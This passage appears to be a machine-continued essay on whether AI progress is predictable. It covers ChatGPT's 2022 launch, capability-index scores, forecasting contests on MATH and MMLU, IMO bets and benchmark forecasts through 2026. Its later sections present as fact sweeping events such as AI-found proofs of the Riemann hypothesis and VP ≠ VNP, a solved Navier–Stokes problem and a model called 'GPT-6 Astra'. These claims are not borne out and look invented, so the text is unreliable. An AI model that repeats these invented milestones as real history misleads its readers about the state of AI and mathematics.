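| ChatGPT (OpenAI), November | Yes | Yes | Free in most countries |

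The most useful comparison is with text-davinci-003, a model from the same family that OpenAI released in the same week and had trained in much the same way. Only ChatGPT became famous, and since little else differed, the reasons must be mainly its conversational training, chat page and free access.

BlenderBot 3 also had a free chat page but drew far less interest than ChatGPT, so a free chat page alone was not enough. BlenderBot 3 was also a weaker model and available in only one country, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor mattered. Galactica, which Meta presented as a tool for scientists, wrote fluent but false scientific text, and Meta withdrew the public version after heavy criticism. ChatGPT had the same fault, and OpenAI's launch post listed it first among the limitations. People may have forgiven it more easily in a free experiment for general use than in a scientific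 reference tool.

In an April 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google had thought of the product first but kept LaMDA inside the company because the internal version he saw was more toxic and Google set a higher standard for release. He added, according to the transcript published by Cheeky Pint, that OpenAI was lucky to see how people used its models for programming, where the improvement from one GPT version to the next may have been more obvious. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. Pichai has an interest in making the gap look small, but if he is right, OpenAI gave the public its first experience of a good chatbot only months earlier than Google would have.

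### ChatGPT on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no separate entry for the model that OpenAI launched in November 2022. The table shows the closest entries, from an earlier version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Date in the index | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0 to 111.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
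| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | April 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9 to 118.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |

The largest step in this table, 14 points, falls between January and March 2022, more than eight months before the launch. If the dates and scores are right, the public hardly noticed OpenAI's biggest gain of the year. But the ranges overlap, so the step may have been much smaller. The March date could also be too early if some of the scores behind the GPT-3.5 entry came from later versions.

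Later versions of GPT-3.5 don't suggest a leap at the launch either. In the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI scores the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113.0 and the November 2023 version at 118.2. These scores are too imprecise to rule out a jump of a few points in November 2022. GPT-4 stands out more clearly because it led for a year, while the typical leader since then has lasted only about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

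### Ease of use as an ability

ChatGPT changed more than the public's awareness of AI, because working out what an untrained person wants from a badly worded request is a skill, and GPT-3 was much worse at it. A developer could make up some of the difference by spending an hour on the prompt, but most people would not have known to try. Whether AI became more capable in 2022 therefore depends partly on whether a test measures what an expert or an ordinary person can get out of a model.

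Most benchmarks at the time consisted of short questions in a fixed format, so they captured little of the improvement from InstructGPT and would probably have missed any further gain from ChatGPT's conversational training. A better test would have been to give inexperienced users a real task and record how many finished it. Nobody appears to have run such a test on GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so the size of the gain in usability remains unknown.

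The increase in users also changed the risks. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team had not considered ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. After the launch, Agarwal said, problems the team already knew about became critical. Schulman had underestimated how much people would probe and care about ChatGPT's political views. A safety review that looked only for new abilities would have found little to worry about, even though tens of millions of people were soon testing the model's limits.

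On 1 December 2025, three years after Google's code red and two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT. Google's model now led the capability index, but ChatGPT was still more widely used. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had 650 million monthly users. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on the September 2026 edition of the index, slightly below the 153.9 that the trend line for reasoning models gives for its release date. Altman's code red, like Google's in 2022, was a response to a competitor and did not coincide with any visible break in the trend.

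## Forecasting records on mathematics and knowledge benchmarks

ChatGPT surprised many people who had not been following language models, but their surprise is weak evidence that nobody could have predicted it. Forecasting contests are a better test of predictability, because entrants study the subject, record numerical predictions in advance and earn money for accuracy.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released the MATH benchmark, set up a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions; MMLU, which consists of exam questions; a video-recognition test; and a test of recognising images altered to mislead the program. Each benchmark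 had a prize pool of $5,000.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9% when the contest opened, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best score was 67.5%. They had given scores this high almost no chance on either test, and had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on video and somewhat slower on altered images, but both results were within the range the forecasters had thought possible.

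### One model on the last day

The forecasters missed on MATH because of a single model, Minerva, whose results Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best score until then had been about 7%, so the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic if the question had closed a day earlier.

Steinhardt checked whether the forecasters were simply unskilled. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, so some ranges were narrower than the forecasters wanted. But one entrant, Eli Lifland, thought there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

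Minerva combined several improvements, which Steinhardt (2022) lists in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages, keeping the mathematical notation that earlier collections had often removed. The model wrote out its reasoning, solved each problem many times and gave its most common answer. Choosing the most common answer added almost 17 points, and using the 540-billion-parameter version instead of the 62-billion one added 7. No single change accounts for the 43-point gain. The paper that popularized this kind of written reasoning came out months after the 2021 forecasts.

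It is hard to say whether the gain was a discontinuity, because there was almost no earlier trend. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had published scores on MATH when the contest opened. The reader also noted that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Steinhardt later found that scores on new benchmarks often rise very quickly at first and then more slowly. A forecaster who knew that history would still have found 50% surprising, but probably less so.

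### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour making their own forecasts of June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. Scores on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and would reach 85.1% if that pace continued. Steinhardt guessed that progress would slow to 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He also listed possible improvements, such as more training data and a better way to choose among a model's answers, and estimated how much each might add. His final median forecasts were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU.

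Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so neither was surprising. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining Minerva's strength in science with Chinchilla's in other subjects would give about 74%, so Hypermind's median for a year ahead was lower than the score existing methods could probably have reached.

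A year of data and a clearer idea of how the models worked had made a large difference. In this case, people who knew the field did better than generalists, although Steinhardt had guessed a year earlier that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind.

### The tournament of 2022

A larger comparison of experts and generalists comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

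| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on all four, but both groups underestimated progress. General caution about new technology does not explain this, because both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. However, the four AI results are not independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of language models would have underestimated progress on all four.

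Some superforecasters had also missed recent news. In their first round of forecasts, they put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

### Olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. They had spent months looking for something to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem and about a 20% chance that one would reach bronze or silver.

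AI systems reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. The systems failed to solve problem 6, usually the hardest, so his narrower prediction held. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, which earns him one bit of credit on the usual logarithmic scale:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), about 0.13 bits. An observer who had no other evidence and took both forecasts as carefully considered would respond to one bit in Yudkowsky's favour by doubling the weight given to his judgement relative to Christiano's. Christiano thought the forecasts were not careful enough to justify a large change.

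The result is also weak evidence about their main disagreement. Christiano wrote in advance that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the bet would be a poor test of his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. But he said a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%.

An AI system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Gold followed a year later, and in July 2026 several systems scored a perfect 42. People in 2022 had good reason to think gold by 2025 was unlikely, but it would have been much less surprising to anyone who had seen the silver result.

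### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, at least some forecasters had become much better at predicting benchmark scores. The website AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The benchmarks included Cybench (hacking puzzles), OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and FrontierMath (extremely difficult mathematics problems). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

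| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened, or after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were wrong by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 points for a forecast of no change from the scores in the second column. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, respondents predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

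The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because some people could answer after seeing a much higher score. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI then announced 24% for o3 before it closed. Cotra submitted her forecast about a week before the announcement. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

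Respondents predicted benchmark scores well but made their largest error on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, but they reached about $30 billion.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress. Following the same people over time should make it easier to tell a change in expectations from a change in who answers.

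### A forecast that aged within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's longest reported time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be at least 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the record, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but it made the 24-hour prediction look too low. By March, Cotra had raised the year-end prediction to more than 100 hours.

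Cotra's January forecast was close to a reasonable extrapolation. If the record of 4 hours and 49 minutes had kept growing at METR's long-run rate, doubling every 207 days, it would have reached about 18 hours by the end of December. The faster rate seen on the same tasks since 2023, doubling every 165 days, would have given 26 hours. METR published its revised tasks later in January, and the doubling time on those, 131 days, would have given about 40 hours. In November, on another set of tasks, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The January forecast was probably too low, but her March correction may have been too high.

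Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has been more accurate. She expected the best model to score 169 at the end of 2026, almost exactly the record of 154 plus a year's gain of 15.5 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in the autumn. An index with many tests and a long history was easier to extrapolate than a time horizon measured with too few long tasks.

### Open problems fall

Cotra also estimated that in 2026 AI had about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematics olympiad and about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counted the olympiad problem as solved. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that computer programs had checked. She considered her forecast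 about the paper exceeded in spirit, although readers doubted that an AI could yet explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

Progress varied across her other forecasts. AI was clearly ahead of what she had expected in mathematics, and a little ahead in playing and designing games. It was roughly on schedule in video and practical organising, and no AI had come close to planning a wedding. She estimated that milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

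Larger results followed. In September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

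Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to a blog post that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP means that no formula-like procedure with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant of a matrix.

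The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast for superintelligence a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He argues that AI research, like proving theorems, contains many well-defined problems with results that are easy to check, so the speed of progress in mathematics is a preview of progress in AI research.

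Patel's account of that progress makes it look steeper than it was. He says the models of 2024 could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. But by June 2023, a model had already scored 69.6% on MATH, which consists of such problems. Patel also accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or founding new fields of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work.

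Other forecasters still disagree widely after seeing the same results. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now sees about a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is consistent with his earlier view that progress would be smooth, since smooth progress can also be very fast.

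### A break in 2024 and a threshold in 2026

Epoch AI's mathematics index, which combines competition problems with FrontierMath, jumped and then began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. This break came about two years before Patel's avalanche, earlier than the headlines would suggest. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher on mathematics alone than it did overall. That difference equals less than four months of progress at the recent pace, so it gives no sign of a second large break.

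Steady growth in an AI's ability could still produce a sudden run of proofs, because a proof either works or does not. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve, and an AI's ability rises by one standard deviation a year. Initially it can solve only problems at least three standard deviations easier than average, which is about one of them. A year later it can solve 23, then 159, then 500. People following the news would see almost no proofs at first and then hundreds, even though the AI improved at a constant rate.

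This does not prove that mathematical ability rose steadily in 2026. The index covers released models, but companies may have used stronger internal models for some of the proofs. They may also have used far more computing power on a famous problem than anyone uses on a benchmark question. The olympiad can no longer measure progress, since a perfect score cannot improve. Testing each new model on the same list of open problems, with the same amount of computing power, would give better evidence.

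### Forecasters against a straight line

The table compares some of these forecasts with simple extrapolations. For MMLU in 2023, the extrapolation starts from Chinchilla's result in March 2022 and adds 1.2 points a month, the rate Steinhardt estimated.

| Quantity | Forecast | Simple extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | No usable trend | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 53.9%, the record since 2020 | 67.5% |
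| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% (Hypermind), 73% (Steinhardt) | 85.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% (Hypermind), 82% (Steinhardt) | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (Cotra) | 18 to 40 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 (Cotra) | 169 | 166 in the autumn |

Extrapolation would not have helped the forecasters of 2021. There were too few results on MATH before Minerva to form a trend, and the record score on MMLU had not changed for a year, according to the dates on its leaderboard. For 2023, a straight-line extrapolation would have been very accurate on MMLU but far too high on MATH, where the rate of progress had come almost entirely from one model. Steinhardt's MATH forecast was more accurate than the straight line because he expected progress to slow after a large early gain.

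Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, including those on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which favors these simple rules. For benchmark records, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) found that a statistical model of past improvements could beat the assumption of no change. It concluded that sudden large gains were relatively unlikely but could not be ruled out.

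### What a bad miss can mean

These cases suggest several reasons why forecasters can be surprised without a sudden jump in AI ability. They can overlook a visible trend. Some who underestimated Cybench scores, for example, had stressed the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the trend in earlier scores. Others misjudged what companies would report, expecting them to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

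New benchmarks give forecasters few past scores to extrapolate from. Scores on MATH jumped within about a year and a half of its publication, and scores on FrontierMath jumped in less than two months. Designers often choose problems that current models cannot solve, so the first scores are near zero and show little about how close the models are to solving them. A later jump may therefore be real on that test without departing from any trend in general ability.

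Investment is also hard to foresee. The 2021 forecasters would have needed to guess that Google would put so much effort into mathematics within a year. Christiano's olympiad forecast had the same weakness, because a company can quickly put money into a neglected field.

A badly missed forecast can be weak evidence of a sudden jump. As a rough illustration, suppose forecasters miss badly on 90% of jumps and on 50% of cases of fast but smooth progress. A bad miss then raises the odds of a jump by a factor of only 1.8. A miss is stronger evidence if smooth progress surprises forecasters less often, as it did Steinhardt and Metaculus in 2023.

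Under the same assumptions, an accurate forecast is stronger evidence against a jump, because it divides the odds of a jump by five. But the forecast has to cover the period in which the jump might have happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but it is no evidence against o3's leap, which came while people were still filling in the survey.
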